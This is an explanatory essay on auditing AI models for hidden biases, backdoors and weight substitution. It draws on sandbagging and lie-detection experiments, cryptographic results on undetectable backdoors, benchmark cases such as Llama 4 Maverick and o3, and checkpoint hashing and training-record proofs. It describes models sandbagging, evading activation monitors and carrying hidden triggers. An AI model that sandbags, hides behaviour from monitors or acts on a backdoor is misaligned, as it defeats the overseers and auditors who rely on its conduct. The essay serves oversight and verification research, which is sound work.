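More access could make detectors worse at catching a new kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on models told to deceive, then tested them on models that gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. With the most training data and the deepest access, the detectors scored 0.49 on a Llama model and 0.47 on a Mistral model, no better than chance. They did better on these lies when they saw only the words and their probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a detector with access to activations picks up details specific to the lies it has seen. The blue team's probes were trained in a similar way, on models told to play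 an honest or a dishonest character, so the team's distrust of them looks more reasonable.

### Fragile evidence or costlier concealment

Several results support the view that white-box evidence is too fragile to rely on. Training a model not to confess eliminated the average benefit of five white-box tools, and a habit of using double negatives confused the probes. In each case, nobody had optimised the models against the tools, as someone might before a real audit. The sandbagging game ruled out such optimisation, but Taylor and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models can be trained to evade activation monitors. An honest developer could cause a similar problem by accident. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that using a monitor's output as a training signal may teach the system to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping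 it.

On the other hand, the sandbagging models Cedar and Oak could each be caught by at least one method. The blue team found no clues in Cedar's answers but did find some in its activations. Oak's activations revealed nothing, but training it on one example would have exposed it. A developer who doesn't know which methods an auditor will use has to prepare for all of them, and that preparation can damage the model's other skills. Even the models that weren't sandbagging were hard to fine-tune without such damage, and the red team dropped the hacking exercises for two of them because their scores had fallen by around ten points.

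An auditor can also improve her tools after the developer has finished training. In February, the honesty-steering tool did worse than plain chat, but within months a better version outperformed the original on the same models. If the auditor is allowed to keep the file or return to it, the developer has to worry about future tools as well. But this advantage depends on keeping her methods secret, because a company that knows them can test Tern against them before the audit and keep adjusting the model until they find nothing.

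The second view seems better supported as long as the developer does not use the auditor's tools in training, and it applies mainly to positive findings. If a tool suggests a bias and the model then shows that bias when asked ordinary questions, the tool's reliability no longer matters. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

Suppose Tern's auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden bias, and her method never raises a false alarm. If it finds 86.6% of hidden behaviours, as the best tool did on its most favourable group of models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.5%. If it finds 22.2%, the average across all tools on the hardest group, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%, and she can't tell which group Tern belongs to.

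Those figures come from behaviours that researchers planted through narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Whether any tool could make a clean result conclusive is partly a theoretical question.

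## Is there a limit in principle to what inspecting weights can rule out?

A backdoor is especially hard for an auditor to find because only its secret trigger activates it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a model to detect fraudulent returns. The model is right 90% of the time, but its maker has built it so that a tiny change to any return, such as a different abbreviation in the address, makes the model accept it as honest. The maker can then sell the right changes to tax evaders.

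In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect in a simple type of model trained with an algorithm called random Fourier features. An auditor who has only the weights may therefore have no feasible way to rule out a backdoor. But *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, distinguishes this static task from a dynamic one, in which the auditor also has a particular input and must decide whether it triggers a backdoor.

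### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the dynamic task into a game. In the game, a model is a function that outputs 0 or 1 for every input. The attacker may only use functions from a class *F*, and a backdoor may change the output on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function *f* from *F* and a distribution of inputs.
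2. Chance picks the trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from *F*. It must disagree with *f* on *x\**, but on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets *f* with a random input or *f\** with *x\**. She sees the function's full description, can draw more random inputs, and has to decide which pair she has.

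The class is defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if a defender can use a single method to win with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker, compared with a probability of one half from guessing.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is random. Suppose two versions of Tern agree on everything except one question about running shoes. If the attacker could choose both versions and the question, the defender could not tell from either file which version was the original. A dishonest developer would choose its own trigger, so the game is easier for the defender than a real audit.

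### Unlimited computing power

If the defender can compute for as long as she likes, the best confidence she can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · *ε*)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(*F*), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Take the rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is at least *t*". A single number can get either answer, but no such rule gives 1 to the number 3 and 0 to the number 5, so the VC dimension is 1. A more flexible class makes it easier for an attacker to change one answer without disturbing the others.

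The defender trains a fresh model on the suspect model's outputs for a limited number of random inputs, then runs it on the input she was given. She repeats this with new samples and takes the majority output. If this differs from the suspect model's output on that input, she reports a backdoor.

Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. Each fresh model learns from about 200,000 inputs, so its sample has at most a 20% chance of including a changed answer. Most of the fresh models therefore learn the original function, and the proof limits the defender's error to about 0.15%. If the backdoor changed one answer in a thousand, the defender could use only about 200 inputs per model, and the same calculation would give no guarantee. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game because the function has to be more unusual to contain it.

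According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For Tern, with 70 billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change far fewer than one answer in 70 billion. Ordinary testing can find backdoors that affect a large share of answers, but an auditor who asks 10,000 random questions has only a 1% chance of triggering one that affects one question in a million. Neither method offers much assurance about the many possible backdoors between these extremes. The theoretical limit may be too pessimistic, since ARC notes that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks and that learning often works better in practice than the bounds imply.

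### Limited computing power

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so it is useless for large inputs. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to train the models that vote. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, as long as the backdoor is rare enough.

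A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class in which each function is a huge table of random answers. A few entries give no information about the rest, so nobody can learn the table from them. But any two tables disagree on about half of their entries, so an attacker who has to stay close to the original has no other table to use. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example is contrived, and their proof relies on an idealised source of randomness that every program can consult. They have not found a natural example.

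Decision trees are closer to a natural example, because defending them takes less work than learning them. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf *k* tests deep receives one input in 2^*k*.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor may change at most one in 2^40 answers (2^40 is about a trillion). The defender follows her input to its leaf and reports a backdoor if the leaf is at least 20 questions deep. False alarms are rare because each leaf that deep receives at most one input in 2^20. There are at most 1,000 such leaves, so an ordinary input reaches one less than 0.1% of the time.

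She also rarely misses a backdoor. Suppose the trigger passes through *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths as the trigger, which is at least one input in 2^(*a*+*b*). To stay within the limit, the attacker needs *a* + *b* to be at least 40. Because the trigger was chosen at random, *a* is below 20 more than 99.9% of the time, and *b* must then be above 20.

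This defence runs the tree once and needs no further examples. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses the way the model reaches its answer, much as white-box auditors hope to do with activations. They also describe an obstacle to extending it, found by Thomas Read. A logical formula can be altered so that its output changes on just one input, even though every gate in the altered formula regularly receives every combination of signals. A defender looking for unusual activity would find none, but rewriting the altered formula in an equivalent form would expose a part that almost never switches on.

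No efficient defence works for Boolean circuits of polynomial size if two cryptographic assumptions hold. These circuits are networks of simple logic gates, and ARC considers them about as expressive as neural networks. The first assumption is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exists, meaning a program that rewrites circuits so that no efficient observer can tell which of two identically behaving circuits a rewritten version came from.

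The attacker in the proof uses a function whose outputs look random, so the defender cannot predict the output on the trigger from the outputs on other inputs. Obfuscation then hides the change to this one output. Even given the whole circuit and the trigger, an efficient defender can do only negligibly better than chance at detecting the backdoor. The circuit does contain enough evidence for a defender with unlimited time to detect it, because the backdoor affects a single input and the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially.

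### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues propose cleaning models without first checking them for hidden flaws, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. Their idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45 without asking for that sum directly, the user picks a random number, such as 80. She asks for 37 + 80, which gives 17, then 45 − 80, which gives 65, and finally 17 + 65, which gives 82. If she repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, she will almost certainly get the right answer, even if the program is wrong about 37 + 45.

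The same approach works for a model that predicts a quantity with a nearly linear relationship to its inputs. To check one input, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, gets the model's predictions for both, and extrapolates to the input she is checking. She repeats this and takes the median. Each input she picks is random when considered on its own, so a backdoor that affects few inputs will seldom affect it. The number of queries does not grow with the number of features in the data, but precision falls as features are added. With 1,000 features, the model's error on most inputs has to be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defender wants to guarantee. For some other tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, Goldwasser and colleagues can rebuild an entire clean model.

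None of this requires access to the weights, but the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample. She must also know that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear one, and the attacker must have no control over that pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues show that without some assumption of this kind, cleaning a model through queries cannot in general take fewer resources than training a new one. They describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether common real-world data would satisfy such an assumption.

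Language models fit these conditions poorly. When a shopper asks Tern for running shoes, many different answers could be acceptable, so there may be no single correct answer to recover. Nobody has shown that good answers follow a simple formula, either.

### How much carries over to a language model

The theorem about circuits shows that no single efficient method works against every attacker who can use any circuit. Neither this theorem nor the 2022 result shows that a developer could plant an undetectable backdoor in a large language model. In the theorem's proof, the attacker also chooses the original function and makes its answers look random, while Tern's company needs a model that can hold a conversation. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) claims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern neural networks, so the gap between these results and large language models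 may be narrowing.

Another objection is that ordinary training would not produce cryptography by accident. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) responds by hypothesizing that safety training could itself act as the attacker, and tests the hypothesis's predictions on one purpose-built task. The objection is relevant to models that become deceptive on their own, but it offers little reassurance about Tern's company, which could hire a cryptographer to add the cryptography deliberately.

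*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. An attacker can install such a backdoor only if the model can learn to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then run the same training and recover the rule for recognising the trigger.

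Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the trigger depended on the number in a single secret position. The attacker's models learned to recognise the trigger in new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. In the other, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides did no better than chance. The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

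The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which Tern's auditor would not have. Kaneko also tried a defender who found likely triggers with a search tool and labelled them by watching how the backdoored model responded. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight pieces of text, but mostly failed at ten. The tool was also given the exact sentence that the backdoor made the model produce, whereas a real auditor would have to guess what kind of misbehaviour to look for. A dishonest developer can also edit the weights directly. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor relies on some channel other than the labels.

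The dynamic defences have to run wherever the model answers its users, which is a practical weakness when the developer is the suspect. A customer who runs a purchased model on her own computers can check or clean each answer. Tern runs on its company's servers, so an auditor would need the company's cooperation to do the same, and she would have to trust the company not to bypass her checks.

ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained could make detection feasible even in the worst case. In the circuit proof, for example, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger. Tern's company would hold any such key and also writes the training records.

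## How often has the tested model differed from the released one?

In several documented cases, a developer published test results for one version of a model and released another to the public. These cases come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and the testers saw the model's answers but not its weights. Nobody can estimate a rate from these cases, because they became known only when a developer disclosed the difference or outsiders happened to notice it.

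### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta's press release highlighted the model's score on LMArena (also known as Chatbot Arena), a site where visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. Maverick's rating of 1417 put it in second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

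That rating belonged to a different model. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison quotes, credited the score to "an experimental chat version", and Meta's materials described this version as optimised for conversation. Researchers found the admission in the small print. According to Interconnects' *Llama 4*, many users had already commented that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than on other services, even when they used Meta's recommended system prompt.

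LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. In these, the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena ranked the released version 32nd, 30 places below the experimental one. The gap in rank overstates the difference, since neighbouring models often have very close scores.

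A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality that users reported to outside services still adjusting their software. That may have been true of some services, but it does not explain the LMArena result, because Meta had submitted a different model there. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and announced that it was changing its policies. The Verge notes that Meta had not explicitly broken the site's rules.

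Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which reports the interview, also mentions that LeCun had claimed almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama. His admission is that of a senior insider, but it may not be first-hand.

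### Choosing the best of many variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many candidates. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had 27 private variants on LMArena in a single month before the Llama 4 release. The site allowed a few developers to test models privately and publish only the scores they liked. It did not require them to release every model they tested, and did not guarantee that the ranked version matched the one customers could use.

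Choosing the best score can inflate a rating even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 identical models each get a rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will, on average, be about 20 points too high by luck. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes how much this matters in practice. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and points out that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues also had a stake in the dispute, since several of them worked at Cohere, which submits models to the site.

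LMArena's reply addresses luck, but new votes on the winning variant do not help if the developer then releases a different one, as Meta did. The freedom to choose which variant is tested would be a more serious problem in an audit. Tern's company could run the auditor's likely tests on 27 variants and hand over the one that looked most innocent. This would give it a cleaned checkpoint without altering any weights for that purpose.

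### The two versions of o3

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract reasoning. (ARC Prize is a nonprofit unrelated to the Alignment Research Center.) OpenAI released o3 the following April, and ARC Prize tested it again. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives both sets of results:

| Version | Computing power per task | Score |
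|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | Low | 76% |
| Preview, December 2024 | High | 88% |
| Released, April 2025 | Low | 41% |
| Released, April 2025 | Medium | 53% |

OpenAI itself confirmed at the release that the public o3 was not the preview version ARC Prize had tested, and ARC Prize added a note to its original announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI explained that it had fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products, and that this model could process images while the preview handled only text. The preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on it. The company also said that the preview had used more computing power than the product would offer, so users should not expect the same results.

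This last difference makes it impossible to say how much of the gap came from the weights. The two versions used different amounts of computing at their "low" settings, and the preview's high setting used 172 times as much as its low one. ARC Prize also tried the released model at its high setting, but the model returned answers to only 37 of 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, a score ARC Prize considers unrepresentative because the easier tasks tended to finish first.

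OpenAI was more open about o3 than Meta had been about Maverick, but the practical problem was similar. The "o3" that customers could buy in April was a different model from the one whose test results had made headlines in December.

### Filters and shifting scores in 2026

Testers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026 as the public version of its Claude Mythos 5, could get answers from a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, explains that automatic filters screened every prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity, biology and the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. The coding app Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log but not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had been grading. Customers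 who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal when a prompt was flagged, unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 try it.

The testing company Vals AI published scores for Fable 5 under both rules. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When every refusal counted as a failure, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, found that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and published one blended score. These differences required no change to either model's weights. Testing Fable 5 without its filters would not have solved the problem, because the public could not use that version and Anthropic could adjust the filters at any time.

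In September 2026, OpenAI changed several scores on the launch page of GPT-6 Astra within hours of publishing it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. Astra's rate of invented answers fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. The score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini it was looking into restoring the lower figure, because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. A reasoning level normally controls how long a model works on a problem without changing its weights.

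OpenAI's general explanation was that most scores vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run" (the scaffold is the software around the model). It said it intended the corrections to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. This plausibly explains small changes, and OpenAI did note on the page that each score was the maximum at any level of effort. But the explanation also implies that a published score may not come from the exact checkpoint in the product, and readers cannot tell from the page which scores this affects.

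The software around a model can cause far larger differences than those. When ARC Prize tested Astra on a newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, the model scored 63% with the standard set of tools and 99.9% with a more powerful set.

### Ordinary causes of a mismatch

Tern's engineers could make the deployed model differ from the audited one in many ways without intending to deceive anyone. Only some of these involve a change to the weights:

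| Cause | What the engineers do | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Round each weight so that the model needs less memory | Yes, nearly all of them, usually by small amounts |
| Adapter | Add a small set of extra weights for one customer or task | The original weights stay the same unless the engineers merge the adapter into them |
| System prompt | Rewrite the standing instructions | No |
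| Routing | Send some requests to a cheaper or safer model | No, but another model's weights produce those answers |
| Safety filter | Block or redirect certain inputs or outputs | No, although the filter may be a model with its own weights |
| Silent update | Replace something in the service without telling users | Yes if they load a new checkpoint, no if they change only the prompt or software |

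The amount of change in the weights is a poor guide to how much users should worry. Quantisation changes nearly every weight, as it did in Tern's file, yet the model might answer most questions much as before. Adding an instruction to Tern's system prompt to recommend the sister company's shops would change no weights but could bias every conversation about shopping.

Whether the tested and released models count as different can depend on how an adapter is stored. In a common design, an adapter consists of two small tables of numbers, A and B, whose product BA has the same shape as one of the model's large tables, W. The server can keep W unchanged and add the adapter's contribution as it computes each answer, or engineers can compute W′ = W + BA once and store the result. Users get the same answers either way, apart from small rounding differences, but an auditor who compares just the main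 file will find a change only in the second case.

A mismatch therefore gives the auditor a reason to ask questions, though it may have an innocent explanation. Statistical tests can indicate that two sets of answers probably came from different models. To understand why, she needs to know when the change happened, whether the company disclosed it, and whether it made the audited version look better than the public one. Maverick raised more suspicion than an ordinary compressed model would have because Meta had tuned the tested version for the kind of conversation the voters were judging.

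### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen is the best-documented example of a company that built a product to behave differently under test. Carmakers in the United States had to show that a car's exhaust stayed within legal limits while the car ran on rollers in a laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported results for two Volkswagens that had passed the laboratory test. On the road, the Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

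For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled cars to fix the supposed fault, but regulators tested them again and found little improvement. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its next year's diesel models without a proper explanation. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars' software recognised a test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and ran the full emission controls only during one.

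The road measurements showed a mismatch, but regulators could establish that it was deliberate only through their power to withhold approval. Volkswagen's early excuses resembled the ordinary explanations an AI company might give for a mismatch, some of which would be true for an honest company.

The Volkswagen case differs from weight substitution because customers drove cars with the same software that passed the test. Anyone who took the tested car's software apart could in principle have found the cheat. The equivalent in AI is a model that recognises an audit and behaves well during it. An auditor who holds that model's weights has the evidence, even if she lacks the tools to read it. Weight substitution is more like sending the laboratory a specially built car with no cheat to find.

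The engineers also had advantages that Tern's auditor lacks. They could put their instruments on a car that the public drove, whereas she can only send questions to Tern's public service. They knew which gas to measure and its legal limit, but she might never think to ask about running shoes. A car stays with its owner as evidence, while Tern's company could replace the weights on its servers as soon as it heard about an investigation.

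### What benchmark cases can say about audits

A benchmark submission is a much weaker test of a developer's honesty than a white-box audit. Meta and OpenAI gave testers access to a model's answers and did not claim to be handing over the weights of the final product. LMArena's rules did not rule out custom versions, and ARC Prize could tell from the word "preview" that o3 might change. The incentives also differ, because a developer enters a benchmark to show how capable its model is, but in a safety audit it may want the model to look less capable or less biased than it is.

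These cases show that companies keep several versions of a model, choose which one outsiders test, and sometimes use the same name for different models. None of them shows a frontier developer giving an auditor false weights, but a dishonest developer would need to do little more than this to mislead an auditor.

None of these examples is such a case, but that is only weak evidence that it does not happen. Most outside evaluators still have only black-box access, as Charnock and colleagues observed, so developers have had few chances to hand over false weights. A successful substitution would also be hard to notice. Maverick's substitution came to light because Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement and anyone could run the released weights and compare the answers. Tern's auditor could not count on either, so she would need the company to commit to a particular file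 before it knew what she would test.

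## What do hashes, signatures and training records prove about a checkpoint?

A company can commit to a file without showing it to anyone by publishing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Anyone who later receives the file can compute the hash again and check that it matches. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. Nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or how to recover a file from its hash.

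### One changed number in four files

Developers usually split a large model into several files. Suppose Tern had only eight weights, stored as whole numbers in four files, and the fingerprint of two numbers *x* and *y* was the last three digits of 37*x* + 59*y*. File A contains 12 and 40, which gives 2,804, so its fingerprint is 804. The company then builds a Merkle tree by combining the fingerprints in pairs with the same rule until only one, the root, is left.

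| | Audited copy | Fingerprint | Altered copy | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A | 12, 40 | 804 | 12, 40 | 804 |
| File B | 7, 25 | 734 | 7, 25 | 734 |
| File C | 31, 8 | 619 | 31, 9 | 678 |
| File D | 19, 66 | 597 | 19, 66 | 597 |
| A and B | 804, 734 | 054 | 804, 734 | 054 |
| C and D | 619, 597 | 126 | 678, 597 | 309 |
| Root | 054, 126 | 432 | 054, 309 | 229 |

Someone has changed an 8 to a 9 in file C, which changes the root from 432 to 229. To find the altered file, the auditor compares the two branches below the root, then the two files below the branch that differs. With a thousand files, she would need about ten such steps. The company can also prove that file C belongs to the checkpoint without revealing the other files. It gives the auditor file C and the fingerprints 597 and 054, and she computes the root herself.

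The rule in this example is not secure. It has only 1,000 possible results, compared with 2^256 for SHA-256, so a dishonest company could quickly find other weights with the root 432.

### Commitments, signatures and public logs

If Tern's company publishes a root hash on 1 May and the auditor receives a file with the same root hash on 1 June, she knows that the company had fixed the file's exact contents by 1 May. But the company could publish hashes of 30 checkpoints and decide later which one to reveal. The commitment is much more useful if the company must also state the file's purpose, such as "the version we intend to release as Tern", and can name only one file for that purpose.

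A signature can identify a hash's publisher, which the hash alone cannot do. To sign a file, the company applies a secret key to the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. In 2025, Google announced the first stable version of a library for signing AI models, which it developed with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer as part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The library can sign a whole folder of model files. It works with Sigstore, a set of tools that ties each signature to the login identity of a person or an automated process, so developers don't have to guard a secret key for years.

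Tern's company could sign one model for the auditor and another for its customers, and both signatures would be valid. Security engineers call this a split-view attack. Sigstore defends against it with a transparency log, which is a public list of signatures. If the auditor and the customers accept only models whose signatures appear in the log, the company has to enter both versions there. Anyone who reads the log can then see two different hashes for the same release of Tern.

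The log must also look the same to everyone. Its operator can arrange the entries in a Merkle tree, so that two readers can check whether they have seen the same list by comparing only the root. Google says the log makes split-view attacks impossible and ensures that every user gets the same model. That holds at most for users who download a model and check its signature. Tern's customers receive only answers, so they have no file to check.

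Google's guarantee also assumes that the training infrastructure is trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable if the aim is to stop an outsider from tampering with a model between the developer and the user. But the guarantee does not help against a dishonest developer, who can use a valid identity to sign a cleaned checkpoint.

### The cost of hashing a large model

Spoczynski and Melara (2025) report in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that an ordinary processor takes several minutes to compute the SHA-256 hash of a 100-gigabyte model and can take tens of minutes for one close to a terabyte. They also estimate that a company with 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each would need 50 to 100 hours to hash them one after another. That is only about a minute per 100 gigabytes, so these figures are rough. A few minutes matter little in a three-week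 audit, but they become a burden for a company that wants to check every model each time a server loads it.

Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing models on the GPUs that run them, which they claim cuts the time from minutes to seconds. GPUs can read their memory at least ten times as fast as ordinary processors, and a Merkle tree lets them hash many pieces of the model at once. The model still has to reach the GPU, and at the 32 gigabytes per second Spoczynski and Melara give for a current connection, transferring Tern's 140 gigabytes would take more than four seconds.

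Hashing on the GPU could also close a security gap. If the CPU checks the file and then copies it to the GPU, someone who controls the machine can change the weights between the check and the copy. The company under audit controls the machine, so the auditor would need hardware the company cannot tamper with to confirm that the check took place.

### What a matching hash leaves open

Two files with the same SHA-256 hash are, for all practical purposes, identical, so the auditor can use the hash to confirm that the file in the secure room is the one the company committed to. A matching hash doesn't show that the model is safe, because a model with a backdoor can be hashed like any other file. So can a cleaned checkpoint, and its owner can publish the hash well in advance. A published hash also doesn't show which file a server has loaded.

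A hash mismatch is also hard to interpret. Tern's compressed file has an entirely different hash from the original, and so would a file with the original weights saved in another format. Similar models do not have similar hashes, so the auditor cannot tell honest compression from weight substitution by comparing hashes. Spoczynski and Melara note that every fine-tuned, compressed or otherwise adapted version needs its own hash and signature.

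The auditor can check a compressed model if the company discloses its exact compression procedure. She applies the procedure to the audited file, hashes the result and compares it with the hash of the company's compressed file. This works only if the procedure gives exactly the same result on her machine as on the company's. Otherwise she would need trusted hardware to attest that the compressed file was made from the audited one.

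### Proof-of-learning

A hash does not show how a company produced a checkpoint. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed a record that would let a developer prove it had trained a model itself. They intended it mainly for disputes over stolen models, in which the thief has the final weights but not the training history.

The developer keeps its regular checkpoints. For each training step, it also logs which examples it used, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the step moves the weights. It encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. The hashes prevent the developer from inventing more convenient examples later.

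The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer claims they were random, she uses a statistical test to compare them with the distribution the developer declared. When Jia and colleagues tried this on two image classifiers, at least one layer failed the test after an average of seven training steps in one model and one step in the other. If training started from an earlier model, that model needs its own record, and so on back to a random start. For Tern, this chain would run from the release candidate back through each round of fine-tuning to the beginning of base training.

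Next, the verifier picks the stretches of training in which the weights changed most. She reruns each one from its saved checkpoint with the logged data and checks that the result is close to the next checkpoint. The match won't be exact, because small numerical differences build up. Jia and colleagues reran the whole training of an image classifier with the same starting weights and the same order of data. The rerun's final weights were about 96% as far from the original model's weights as an independently trained model's weights were. Rerunning one step at a time reduced the error to about 0.1% of that distance, so the verifier has to rerun short stretches.

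Developers already save checkpoints regularly, so the record need not take much extra storage, but checking it can be expensive. If the company saves ten checkpoints in each pass through its data and the verifier reruns one of the ten stretches from each pass, she repeats a tenth of the training. Few auditors could afford that for a model that took months to train on thousands of chips. Other researchers showed that a dishonest developer could forge records that passed the early checks.

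### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) tries to fix these weaknesses and takes on a harder problem. Proof-of-learning is meant to stop a cheat who wants to spend less on computing than honest training would cost. Choi and colleagues consider a developer that has already paid for the training and will spend whatever it can to hide which data it used. Tern's company is closer to this second case.

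Their main repair takes away the developer's freedom to choose the random elements of training. The developer has to compute a seed from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, the d's are the training examples, and r is a short number the developer can vary to run several experiments. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. If the developer later changes one letter in one example, the seed changes and produces a completely different order, which no longer fits the saved checkpoints. The developer therefore cannot easily construct a false history that ends in the same weights.

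The verifier can test the claimed order cheaply because models briefly remember what they have just read. Choi and colleagues measure how well a model with weights W remembers an example d as follows:

M(d, W) = (average error on text held back from training) − (error on d)

Suppose the model's average error on held-back text stays at 3.30. Its error on one training example is 3.28 at the last checkpoint before it trains on that example and 3.10 at the next. M, the gap between the two errors, rises from 0.02 to 0.20, then declines over the following checkpoints as the model forgets. If the record puts the example in a different stretch of training, the jump won't match the recorded position. If the developer made up the checkpoints without training on the example, there should be no jump.

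A developer might also overstate its training, such as by claiming safety training that it only partly carried out. To check, the verifier finds the value below which 10% of the jumps in M for held-back examples fall. Examples that the model trained on seldom have jumps that small. If 5% of the declared examples have jumps below that value, the developer skipped at most about half of the declared examples (5% divided by 10%).

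Choi and colleagues ran these tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on public models with up to a billion. They needed to sample only 1% of the data, and estimated that the new tests took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any reruns. The memory effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the weights change less.

Data that the developer leaves out of the record is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test the model's memory of examples she has never seen. She has to look for stretches of training where the weights moved suspiciously far, and rerun them. In the GPT-2 experiments, this exposed a single stretch to which the researchers had secretly added 5% programming code. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss smaller additions and small direct edits to the weights, so it cannot yet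 detect an inserted backdoor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data is generated during training.

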